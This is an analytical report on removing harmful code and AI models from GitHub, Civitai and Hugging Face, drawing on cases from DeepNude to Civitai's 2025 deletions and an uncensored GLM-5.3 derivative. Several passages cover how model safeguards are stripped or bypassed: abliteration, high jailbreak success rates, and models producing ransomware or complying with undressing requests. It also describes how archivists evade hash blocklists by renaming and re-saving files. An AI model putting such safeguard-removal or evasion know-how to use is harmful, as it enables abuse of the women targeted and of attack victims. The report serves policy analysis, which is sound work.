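GitHub processed 2,023 copyright notices in 2024 and removed 31,151 projects as a result, according to its *Transparency Center*. In 2025 it processed 2,661 notices and removed 47,228 projects. Two months made up nearly half of the 2025 total, which TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* takes as a sign that a few complaints targeted projects with many forks. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* also attributes a jump in early 2024 largely to one takedown. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many different programs GitHub removes.

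GitHub also removes few repositories for a site of its size. In 2015 it removed 8,268 of just under 40 million. In 2023 it had more than ten times as many repositories but removed only about two and a half times as many, as TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024) shows.

Few developers contest takedown notices. In 2024, only 41 notices were contested or withdrawn, and 103 repositories stayed online as a result, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. Perhaps nearly all the complaints were sound, or perhaps developers would rather lose a repository than risk being sued.

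Copyright holders have the most predictable route to getting a project removed, though it may not be the most used. GitHub's summary also lists 30,371 disabled projects under "Appeals and reinstatements", but it is unclear how many of those GitHub had removed for abuse and how many it later restored. Victims of other wrongs have to report a breach of GitHub's rules and wait. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, reported a number of repositories in November 2023. Five months later it had received only automated replies, according to its open letter to the heads of GitHub and Microsoft, *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024).

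### DeepNude

DeepNude was a desktop program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its developers launched it on 23 June 2019. The free version put a large watermark on each picture, and a $50 licence reduced this to a small label marking the picture as fake. A critical article drew so many visitors to the program's website that it failed, and the developers withdrew the program within days. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reports that they claimed 95,464 active users for June.

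By 2 July people were sharing unlocked copies of DeepNude through file-sharing networks and chat servers, one of which had more than 20,000 members. Programmers had fixed bugs, removed the "fake" label and posted reconstructed source code on GitHub. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) explains why withdrawing the program had little effect. DeepNude normally downloaded its trained model from a server, which the developers had switched off, but the model was only 2.1 gigabytes, so people included it with their copies.

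In July, GitHub removed the copies of DeepNude it knew of. It had no rule about tools for making sexual images without consent, so it cited its ban on pornographic content, according to Thalen in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*. By then the program was easy to find elsewhere. Two new websites offered what they called an improved version for $1 a photo or $20 a month. On 19 July the original developers put DeepNude up for sale at $30,000, and it sold to an anonymous buyer.

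In February 2024 NCOSE found the original DeepNude source code on GitHub, where it had either been uploaded again or remained since the 2019 removal. It also counted 68 repositories for "nudification", up from 54 in May 2023. There is no comparable count from before the removal, so these numbers can't show whether it reduced the supply. They suggest that GitHub wasn't systematically looking for copies. The removal probably hindered newcomers who had read about DeepNude and searched for it on GitHub, but hardly anyone who was willing to look further.

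### youtube-dl

youtube-dl is a free program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents US record companies, complained that it circumvented copyright protection, and GitHub took it down. Many developers were angry, since archivists, journalists and people who need accessible versions of videos also used the program.

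The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sent GitHub a technical explanation of why youtube-dl didn't bypass any lock. The maintainer also dealt with some tests in the code that referred to copyrighted works. GitHub restored the project on 16 November, after 24 days. *Confusion Erupts Around Misleading News Surrounding Youtube-dl Takedown* (Crume, 2021) reports that the forks were working the following April. One copy, based on an unofficial version, was still down, and GitHub had not acted on its owner's counter notice.

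The youtube-dl case led GitHub to introduce expert review of circumvention claims and a $1 million fund for developers' legal defence. These claims rose from 63 in 2020 to 645 in 2025, partly because GitHub added questions about circumvention to its complaint form in 2022 and many more complainants began to mark their complaints as involving it.

### Exploit code for Microsoft Exchange

In early March 2021 Microsoft released patches for several flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers were already using the flaws, and tens of thousands of servers remained unpatched. On 10 March a security researcher, Nguyen Jang, published a proof of concept (code that demonstrates how an attack works) on GitHub. GitHub removed it within hours because of the ongoing attacks.

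Some researchers complained that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had long hosted exploits for other companies' products. Others thought it reasonable to hold the code back while so many servers were exposed. Copies were soon circulating elsewhere, so the removal can't have gained administrators much time, but it made the code harder to find for defenders who wanted to test their own servers.

GitHub then invited public comments on its malware rules for 30 days. As Tucker and colleagues describe it, the resulting policy explicitly allows proof-of-concept exploits and dual-use security tools. It forbids using GitHub in an active attack, for instance to deliver malware to victims, and adds a way to appeal. The policy would probably allow the Exchange code, since attackers did not need GitHub to run it.

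### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, a service that pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen funds. GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts the same day.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code on GitHub for teaching and research, with EFF's support. In September the Treasury said the sanctions did not prohibit publishing or studying the code, and GitHub restored the project about six weeks after removing it. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the mixer's unchangeable programs, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

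The takedown mainly affected people who wanted to read or improve the code. It could not stop the mixer. The mixer's core programs run on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared database that no single company controls, and nobody can delete them, including the people who wrote them.

### Nintendo Switch emulators

An emulator lets a computer run software written for a different machine. Yuzu was a popular emulator for Nintendo's Switch console, and Nintendo argued that it illegally circumvented the encryption on Switch games. In March 2024 Yuzu's developers settled Nintendo's lawsuit for $2.4 million and shut the project down.

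Thousands of people had copies of the code, and some used it to start new emulators. Nintendo pursued both the copies and the new emulators. One notice that spring listed more than 8,500 copies of Yuzu, and it was probably the single takedown that caused the jump in GitHub's figures. During 2024 GitHub also removed the successors Suyu, Nuzu, Uzuy, Torzu and Sudachi, according to TorrentFreak. GitLab, a rival of GitHub, had already removed Suyu, which then moved to its own server.

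Players who had downloaded Yuzu could keep using it. The removals harmed development more, because an emulator needs continual work to run new games, and the volunteers who do that work have to find one another. Some of the people affected only wanted to play games they had bought.

### GitHub's rule on deepfake tools

GitHub's first specific rule on tools like DeepNude took effect in May 2024. It forbids projects that are designed for, or in any way encourage, using synthetic media to make non-consensual intimate images or disinformation. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* presents the rule as an extension of GitHub's approach to malware, banning tools built for abuse while protecting research and general-purpose tools.

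The public discussion in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* shows how narrow the rule is. Staff said it would not affect Stable Diffusion or general-purpose programs that work with it. A commenter who asked about uncensored AI models and code for removing a model's safeguards was told that GitHub would generally allow these for research, unless they were specifically for making disinformation or non-consensual intimate images.

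The developer of a well-known face-swapping program joined the same discussion after GitHub warned that it would remove the project in three days. The project's page linked to a site that distributed sexual deepfakes and had a help forum for the program. GitHub's staff offered more time and said they wanted the project to stay, but without such links. NCOSE's *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* later listed the program among several that GitHub had removed under the new rule. Tucker and colleagues confirm that GitHub removed some projects and gave other developers a chance to make changes.

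GitHub had settled an earlier case the same way. In late 2022 it suspended a popular interface for Stable Diffusion because of links to add-ons that produced sexual images of people who appeared to be minors. It restored the project early in 2023, after the developers removed the links, although NCOSE says people could still reach them through GitHub. Changes like these leave the program intact and can only make its abusive uses harder to discover, so their value depends on how many people would otherwise come across those uses by chance.

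### Defenders and victims' advocates

Security researchers object to removing exploit code because attackers keep their copies and share them privately, while many defenders depend on public copies. Defenders study exploits to write software that detects attacks, and run them to check that a patch works. GitHub largely accepts this argument. Its staff also say that millions of computers may rely on a piece of code, so removing it by mistake can break a lot of other software.

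GitHub's response to the XZ Utils backdoor shows that takedowns can hinder defenders. When the backdoor came to light in March 2024, GitHub disabled the project so that nobody would download it unknowingly. This also got in the way of researchers trying to work out what the attacker had done. GitHub blocked the accounts of both the attacker and Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer. It unblocked Collin once it was clear that he was innocent and let him decide when to restore the code.

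The face-swapping developer made a similar case for deepfake tools, arguing that if GitHub drove such projects underground, researchers would have nothing to train deepfake detectors on. The developer also said a planned new tool would now go only to "VIP customers". But the comparison with exploits is weak, because a published exploit loses much of its value when people install the patch, and no equivalent fix stops a photograph from being used in a deepfake. A detector can establish that a sexual image is fake, which may help its target, but the image can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

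Victims' advocates are more concerned about casual offenders than skilled ones. In their view, a respected and easily searched site makes abusive tools look normal and brings them to people who would never have looked for them on a criminal forum. NCOSE reports that in February 2024 GitHub was one of the ten largest sources of visitors to the leading sexual deepfake website, and describes a 15-year-old boy who had been publishing nudification code on GitHub. In 2019, most amateur deepfakes ran on code from eight GitHub repositories, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

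Concentration doesn't prove that removal would reduce abuse, because users can move. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, and many members went to the website that became the largest of its kind. That site lasted until May 2025, when it had more than 650,000 users. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), it closed after a company that provided an essential service cut it off and it lost data. Years of complaints had not closed it, and its users may have moved again.

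The two sides are largely talking about different people, so a platform can partly satisfy both. GitHub can already require users to log in, show them a warning, and keep a repository out of its recommendations. A researcher will log in and click through the warning, while a curious teenager may never see the repository. These measures seem a better first step than removal for code with substantial defensive value, but they would be a weak response to a program whose only purpose is to undress women in images.

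It is uncertain how many casual users a removal deters. Measuring this would require counting downloads, new forks or reported abuse before and after the removal, and comparing the results with those for a similar tool that stayed up. GitHub publishes counts of what it removes, and the only user figures for DeepNude come from its developers and end in June 2019. Ding and colleagues note that no central database tracks all the technologies involved in this kind of abuse, and they recommend building one to help evaluate interventions.

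Tornado Cash is easier to study because the blockchain publicly records every deposit. Deposits fell after August 2022. But the sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service, and its website went offline at about the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to GitHub's removal of the code.

### Which removals lasted

Of the six cases, the removal of the Switch emulators came closest to achieving what the complainant wanted. Three conditions seem to have helped:

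| Code | Was it clearly illegal? | Did a complainant keep searching? | Did it need constant updates? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude | Not in 2019 | No | No | On GitHub in 2024 |
| youtube-dl | Disputed | No | Yes | Restored after 24 days |
| Exchange exploit | No | No | No | Copies elsewhere |
| Tornado Cash | Only while sanctions seemed to cover the code | No | Little | Restored after about six weeks |
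| Switch emulators | Strong claim, never tried in court | Yes | Yes | Removed, with some work moving elsewhere |
| Deepfake tools | Varied, but against GitHub's rules from 2024 | Campaigners, without a legal claim | Some | Some removed, others edited |

If code is clearly illegal, its developers can't get the removal reversed as youtube-dl's did. Someone also has to keep looking for new copies, because a copyright notice covers only those that exist when GitHub processes it. Nintendo has lawyers and a commercial reason to keep looking. The women whom DeepNude's users targeted had no such resources, and most would not have known which program someone had used. If a program needs updates, its removal can take effect over time, because a project that loses its developers gradually stops being useful.

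There are too few cases to tell which condition mattered most. The emulators more or less met all three, and no other project did. Nintendo's lawsuit against Yuzu may also have frightened developers more than any takedown did.

An AI model is more like DeepNude than an emulator, because it is finished when its training ends and a copy will work for years without its maker. Users may want a better model as the technology improves, but someone else can produce it. GitHub's 2024 rule generally permits the kind of code that strips the safeguards from a newer model.

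## Takedowns on model-hosting platforms

Hugging Face and Civitai, rather than GitHub, make most decisions about removing AI models. In 2025 Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of one kind, and what happened to them afterwards is the best available evidence of what taking down a model achieves.

### The two platforms' rules

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content that involves minors, is created without explicit consent, or is used for harassment. It also bans content designed to damage or break into computer systems, and content meant to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas reproduces the wording in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* and *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy is dated April 2025 and was still in place in October 2026. Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend the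 uploader's account.

How these rules apply to a model is often unclear. People can use an adapter of a real woman to make sexual images, or an abliterated language model to make malware, but neither model is itself a sexual image or malware. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) quotes a version of the policy that also prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, which would have covered nearly every model of a real person. But according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the policy did not explicitly forbid such models by July 2025, so Hugging Face may have dropped the clause in its April revision.

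ConductAtlas records one rule that does concern what a model could do. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

Until May 2025 Civitai allowed models of real people but banned showing them in any "mature or suggestive context". In practice the ban applied only to pictures on the site, so an uploader could publish an adapter of a real woman and tag it as pornographic, provided the sample images showed her clothed. Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic models of minors much better, and Hawkins and colleagues found no such models. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing about 5–10 models a month.

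### Reports and checks before upload

Hugging Face relies heavily on its users to find violations. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) encourages users and uploaders to settle conflicts in open discussion, with staff "intervening only when necessary". Anyone can report a repository from its page, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that doing so opens a public discussion. This is reasonable for complaints about a broken model, but a woman who reports an adapter made to generate images of her would draw attention to it under her own username. She can email the company instead. Copyright owners have a separate procedure, much like GitHub's.

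Platform staff sometimes intervene. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a 4chan board, after leaving it available at first. Some users objected that a model is only a tool.

The main automatic check protects people who download models. Hugging Face works with the security firm Protect AI to scan files for malicious code, and users can see the result before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Such a scan can catch some impostor packages, but it doesn't test whether a model will undress someone in a photograph or write ransomware.

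Civitai uses automated classifiers to compare content with its written rules, and says it tests each new rule on hundreds of images before applying it. The classifiers can check the pictures on a model's page, but a platform has to run the model to learn what it can produce.

### The deepfake models on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site launched in November 2022. Users were adding almost 2,400 such models a month in December 2024, when the data end. Four fifths of the tagged models were LoRA adapters.

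The tag was misleading, since more than a thousand of the models had an Instagram tag and one of the people targeted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. For ethical reasons the researchers didn't generate any images, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" and very few had a more explicit tag, but the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The total therefore includes some models that nobody used for sexual images, and the researchers couldn't tell how many.

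The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face. (Flux is a newer family of open image generators.) About 2,080 reproduced an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Only 197 of these models were on Hugging Face, which was a minor host for this material at the end of 2024.

A small group of accounts uploaded most of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had published a "Celebrity" model, half had published only one, and those single models made up about 4% of the total. One account had published 975. Suspending the busiest accounts would probably have slowed the supply more than deleting models one at a time. Hawkins and colleagues recommend banning such accounts and suggest that platforms ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person.

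### The payment processors' demand

Civitai users could post bounties, offering payment for content they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 14 months of these requests and found that tools for steering AI models dominated them. Civitai also sells memberships and an on-site currency, Buzz, which users spend on generating images. It therefore depended on card payment processors, which objected to some of its content.

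In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped people earning money from the likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find, 404 Media reported. In May the company announced that its card processor would still stop serving it on the 23rd. According to an update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the processor left a day early.

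On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, whatever the context. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says the company had to do this that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. The company also cited new AI laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

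Civitai could have made this change at any time in the previous two years, but made it within days once its income was threatened. That suggests payment companies have far more influence over a commercial site than the people whose likenesses it hosts do. But their demands are broad. The ban covered family-friendly pictures and political satire as well as pornography, and at least two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin. Payment companies also have no influence over volunteers who share files for free.

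### Where the deleted models went

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had been collecting data from Civitai, found that the platform deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. That fits the Oxford count. If users had kept adding 2,400 a month, the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" would have grown to about 46,000 by late May, and the total would have been higher because some models of real people lacked the tag.

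Some users had begun saving models earlier in May, when Civitai first mentioned the payment companies, but the deletions came sooner than they expected. One of the archivists told 404 Media that many thousands of models could not be backed up, and a prolific maker of non-consensual images complained of being affected. So the ban disrupted this activity at first.

By July the archivists' chat group had hundreds of members, and they had a program that uploaded Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. Users went to a separate archive site and entered a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its SHA-256 hash. The site showed sample images and links to one or more mirrors on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their hashes.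 404 Media's reporter looked up the hashes on the archive site and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

That is about one in ten of the deleted models, but the true number that survive must be higher. The search covered only copies on one platform that one archive had indexed, and the archivists were still uploading more. The ban also did not remove copies people had already downloaded, and the Oxford study had counted nearly 15 million downloads. The original uploaders may have kept their files too. If not, they could train replacements, and some makers reported needing as few as 20 photographs to do so.

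Even when a file survived, though, some of its users may not have followed it. Someone who used to browse Civitai by name now had to know about the archive, which is a small obstacle for a committed user but possibly a large one for a casual user.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions, and more than a week later the models were still up. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a handful of accounts had uploaded much of the collection. Transformer sent the company links to the models it had reviewed, and reported on 24 July 2025 that Hugging Face had removed some of them. Several were still available, including a video model whose description referred to a film its subject had made at 15. The company had not banned the prolific uploaders, who still had many similar models on the platform. It told Transformer that its team was "always working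 on" finding such content and asked people to report it.

The trade survived at least until early 2026, when the adapters of particular people that Cui and colleagues found through 4chan were still circulating. Their sample doesn't measure what share of Civitai's 50,000 models remained available.

There is even less evidence about use. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a Civitai user's analysis, compared the first four days of July 2025 with the same days of the previous four months and found 12% fewer published images. But the count covers all kinds of images on Civitai, and many people could not pay by card for part of that time. Abusers could also have made just as many images on their own computers. A better test would compare downloads of the same models before the ban and after they reappeared. The archive's list of hashes would make the models easy to match, but no such comparison seems to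 have been published.

### Blocking copies by their hashes

Civitai had the hash of every model it deleted, so it could have helped other platforms to recognise copies. A shared blocklist would work like this:

1. Civitai deletes a model and adds the SHA-256 hash of its file to the list, with the reason for the deletion.
2. Hugging Face computes the hash of each new upload and looks it up.
3. If the hash is on the list and the reason also applies under Hugging Face's own rules, the company holds the upload for a person to review.
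4. Hugging Face runs each new entry against the files it already hosts, in case a copy arrived first.

With invented file names and hashes, the results for one adapter might be:

```
Deleted from Civitai      jane_example_v2.safetensors   b83e...41fd
Renamed and re-uploaded   test_model.safetensors        b83e...41fd   match
Re-saved, then uploaded   test_model.safetensors        07c9...a265   no match
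```

The archivists changed the names and descriptions but still indexed the models by Civitai's hashes. A reporter outside Hugging Face used the spreadsheet to find thousands of copies. Hugging Face could have run the same check on every file it hosted and found any unaltered copy without knowing whose likeness it reproduced.

Unlike lineage tests, SHA-256 comparisons pose no practical risk of accidental matches. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so if a platform compared 2.9 million files with a list of 50,000, the chance of even one accidental match would be less than one in 10⁶⁵. Any false positives would come from people adding the wrong models to the list.

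Re-saving a model file in a slightly different form defeats a blocklist of file hashes. The archivists already had a program for uploading in batches and could have added re-saving to it. Their site could then have linked each old hash to the new file, so its users would hardly have noticed. Finding altered copies requires comparing the weights, which is slower and less certain than matching hashes. A blocklist would therefore have been most effective in the first weeks, before anyone had a reason to evade it.

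Moderators can also use a public archive to find mirrors. Hugging Face staff could have followed the links on the archive site and removed whatever they led to, including altered copies. To prevent this, the archivists would have had to make the site private, which would have limited its reach.

Platforms have long detected known images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with lists of hashes from organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. Many platforms use perceptual hashing tools, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which give similar hashes to images that look alike and so can still match a picture after someone resizes or compresses it. SHA-256 can't do this, and there is no equally established method for matching altered copies of model weights.

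Platforms can also agree more easily on what belongs in a list of abuse images than in a list of models. Possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, and trained analysts confirm what the image shows. Civitai's list would have contained every model of a real person, including the two of Putin, and a platform with narrower rules would have had to sort through it. A model trained specifically to produce child sexual abuse material would be a much clearer entry. Platforms could reasonably start with those models and with adapters that their uploaders advertised as sexual. They could also let uploaders appeal, since a wrong entry would affect the uploader on every participating site.

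Such a list only catches material that somebody has already found. This is a bigger weakness for adapters than for photographs, because a newly trained adapter of the same woman would have a new hash and could be just as harmful.

### The removal of a GLM-5.3 derivative

Hugging Face has been even less consistent with models for hacking. In early October 2026 it removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The uploader had explicitly marketed this version for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the platform. It refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts offered models for offensive security, and the makers of one reported testing it by having it produce ransomware and keyloggers,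 which are programs that record what someone types. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only the one model.

Hugging Face's policy bans content "designed to" gain unauthorised access, and removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that this was the purpose. The model's marketing is easier to judge. GitHub considers how a project is marketed when it applies its rule on synthetic media. If Hugging Face does the same, an uploader can keep a model online by describing it more discreetly. But Hugging Face left up other models with equally blunt descriptions, so it may only have been responding to one report.

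Removing the derivative probably made little difference to what attackers could do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. Their employer, Anthropic, sells competing closed models, so it has an interest in these findings. Still, if the figures are roughly right, an attacker who couldn't find a version with the safeguards removed could use Zhipu's own release instead. That release is also capable, producing working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests.

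Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such a collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but thinks offering stripped models to everyone is different and that Hugging Face needs to discuss it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops an automated tool for removing refusals, replies that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, and that Woodward agrees unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws.

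Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how to remove a model's refusals by editing a small part of it, said he felt "a bit torn". He would like a middle way between models that their developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. Researchers could look for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. That might satisfy a security firm whose only complaint is that a model won't analyse malware, but people who object to any restriction could go on using the existing tools.

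Hugging Face could set a clearer rule by testing models, but a ban on any model that rarely refuses would be too broad, because it would include base models that never had safeguards and might include GLM-5.3 itself. The company could instead restrict a narrower group, such as highly capable models that have had their refusals removed and whose makers advertise them for attacks. For other models that rarely refuse, it could require users to log in and accept conditions, as this uploader chose to do. That wouldn't stop a criminal with a throwaway account, but it would create a record of downloads that might help investigators.

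### Switching off a hosted demo

Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, its hosted apps. It can stop one as completely as OpenAI stopped its retired models.

| | Downloadable model | Hosted demo |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal | Stops new downloads from that page | Stops all use of that demo |
| Existing users | Keep a working copy | Lose access at once |
| Filtering requests and results | Impossible after download | Possible while the demo runs |
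| Easiest replacement | A mirror | Another demo, or the same model on the user's own computer |

Someone can rebuild a removed demo if its model is still available, but running an image model at home takes suitable hardware and some knowledge. Many people who use a free web page would not bother. Demos also matter more now that abusers can make images of a victim without an adapter trained on that person.

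In its July 2026 audit, AI Forensics examined this part of the platform in three ways. It first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, and had a language model read the code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked the text or picture the user submitted.

A missing filter would matter less if the underlying models refused harmful requests. The researchers therefore gave nine leading image-editing models one plainly worded request to undress the person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied.

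AI Forensics published its own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of an image, and recorded the requests they received over a week. There were 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 60% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of these targeted women. Minors were the targets of 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50 requests.

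AI Forensics treats the 73% as a minimum because it had not advertised its Spaces for sexual use. It may not be a minimum, because people whose requests had failed elsewhere may have been more likely to try an unfamiliar tool, and someone who received an error may have reworded the request and tried again. A language model did the sorting, although the researchers checked a sample. It is unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, the experiment shows that people readily bring such requests to an ordinary-looking image editor, so removing only the demos that advertise nudification would miss much of the problem. The audit also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by quality and price, which would be technically easy for the company to delete.

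France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for reporting illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). On 30 July Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask what the company reviewed before a Space became public, how many abusive tools it had found and removed, and how a victim could notify it. She requested answers by 20 August (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

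The letter also addressed Hugging Face's reported defence. The company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools adopted, and reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Users write the code for Spaces in many different ways, so a single filter for all of them may well be difficult to build.

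A platform can test each app without filtering every request. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate images, and its researchers used it to find some Spaces that could. Hugging Face could run a similar test before publishing an image-editing Space and whenever the code changed, and suspend any Space that failed until the developer added a filter. With a million or more Spaces on the platform, it would make sense to start with the popular ones that edit photographs. The EU's ban on nudification tools, due to apply from 2 December 2026, gives the company another reason to run such tests.

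### Nvidia's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the sale is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the platform will stay open and continue to support models from every developer. He lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but doesn't mention changing the content policy. A larger owner could afford to test demos and review uploads. But Nvidia, which sells the chips that many people use to run these models, would also decide how strict to be.

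## Licences that forbid harmful uses

Hugging Face's rules apply only on Hugging Face. A developer that wants to forbid phishing or sexual deepfakes wherever its model is used has to put the ban in the licence. Developers present such bans as a safety measure. Meta, for example, told a 2024 US government inquiry into the risks of open models that its policy for Llama 2 prohibited specific high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote that reply and doubt that a court would enforce most such terms.

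### How a licence can bind strangers

Most people who use an open-weight model have never dealt with its developer. They may have downloaded it from a redistributor or received it inside another program. A licence can still bind them, because it relies on copyright:

1. Copyright law forbids people to copy or adapt a work without the owner's permission. A public licence gives that permission to everyone.
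2. The permission has conditions, such as keeping the author's name on every copy.
3. Someone who breaks a condition loses the permission, so any further copying infringes the copyright, even if that person never agreed to anything.
4. The owner can ask a court for damages or an order to stop, or send a takedown notice to the site that hosts the copy.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of a free software licence were enforceable copyright conditions. A programmer had let anyone copy his model-railway software as long as they kept the credits and notices, and a company had copied it without them.

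A contract is more limited, since it binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer could enforce one against a company that clicked "accept" before downloading a model, but probably not against someone who downloaded the same file from a mirror site.

### Permissive, responsible and company licences

Apache 2.0, the most common permissive licence for AI models, lets people use a model for any purpose. Those who pass it on must include the licence text and keep the existing notices.

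A responsible AI licence (RAIL) adds a list of forbidden uses and requires later distributors to pass the list on. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, for example, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences with such restrictions by the end of 2023, and lists Llama 2 among the notable examples.

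Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, which incorporates an acceptable use policy. The Llama 4 version, as reproduced in the licence collection ScanCode LicenseDB, forbids spam and "impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right". According to ConductAtlas, Meta can end the licence for any breach and require the user to delete every copy. Google has used a separate document, the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy, which the Gemma model cards mention. Google's general policy for generative AI forbids people to "perform or facilitate dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities".

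Suppose that someone trains an adapter that makes an open model write like a bank, and a seller combines the adapter with the model and offers the result as a paid phishing service. The consequences depend on the base model's licence:

| Step | Apache 2.0 | Responsible AI licence | Llama licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the adapter | Allowed for any purpose | The maker must pass on the list of forbidden uses | The maker must start the adapter's name with "Llama", and contributing to fraud breaks the policy |
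| Selling the service | No breach | A breach, because the service spreads false information in order to harm people | A breach, so Meta can end the licence and demand deletion |
| Sending the emails | No breach | A breach if the seller passed on the ban, which is unlikely | Probably the same |

Phishing is a crime whichever licence a model has. However, the seller of the Mixtral-based WormGPT variant did not breach a licence ban on harmful uses, because Mistral AI had released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, which contains no such ban.

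### What the most popular models use

Most of the most-downloaded open models have permissive licences. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 85.0% stated a licence and 61.4% used a permissive one, usually Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63).

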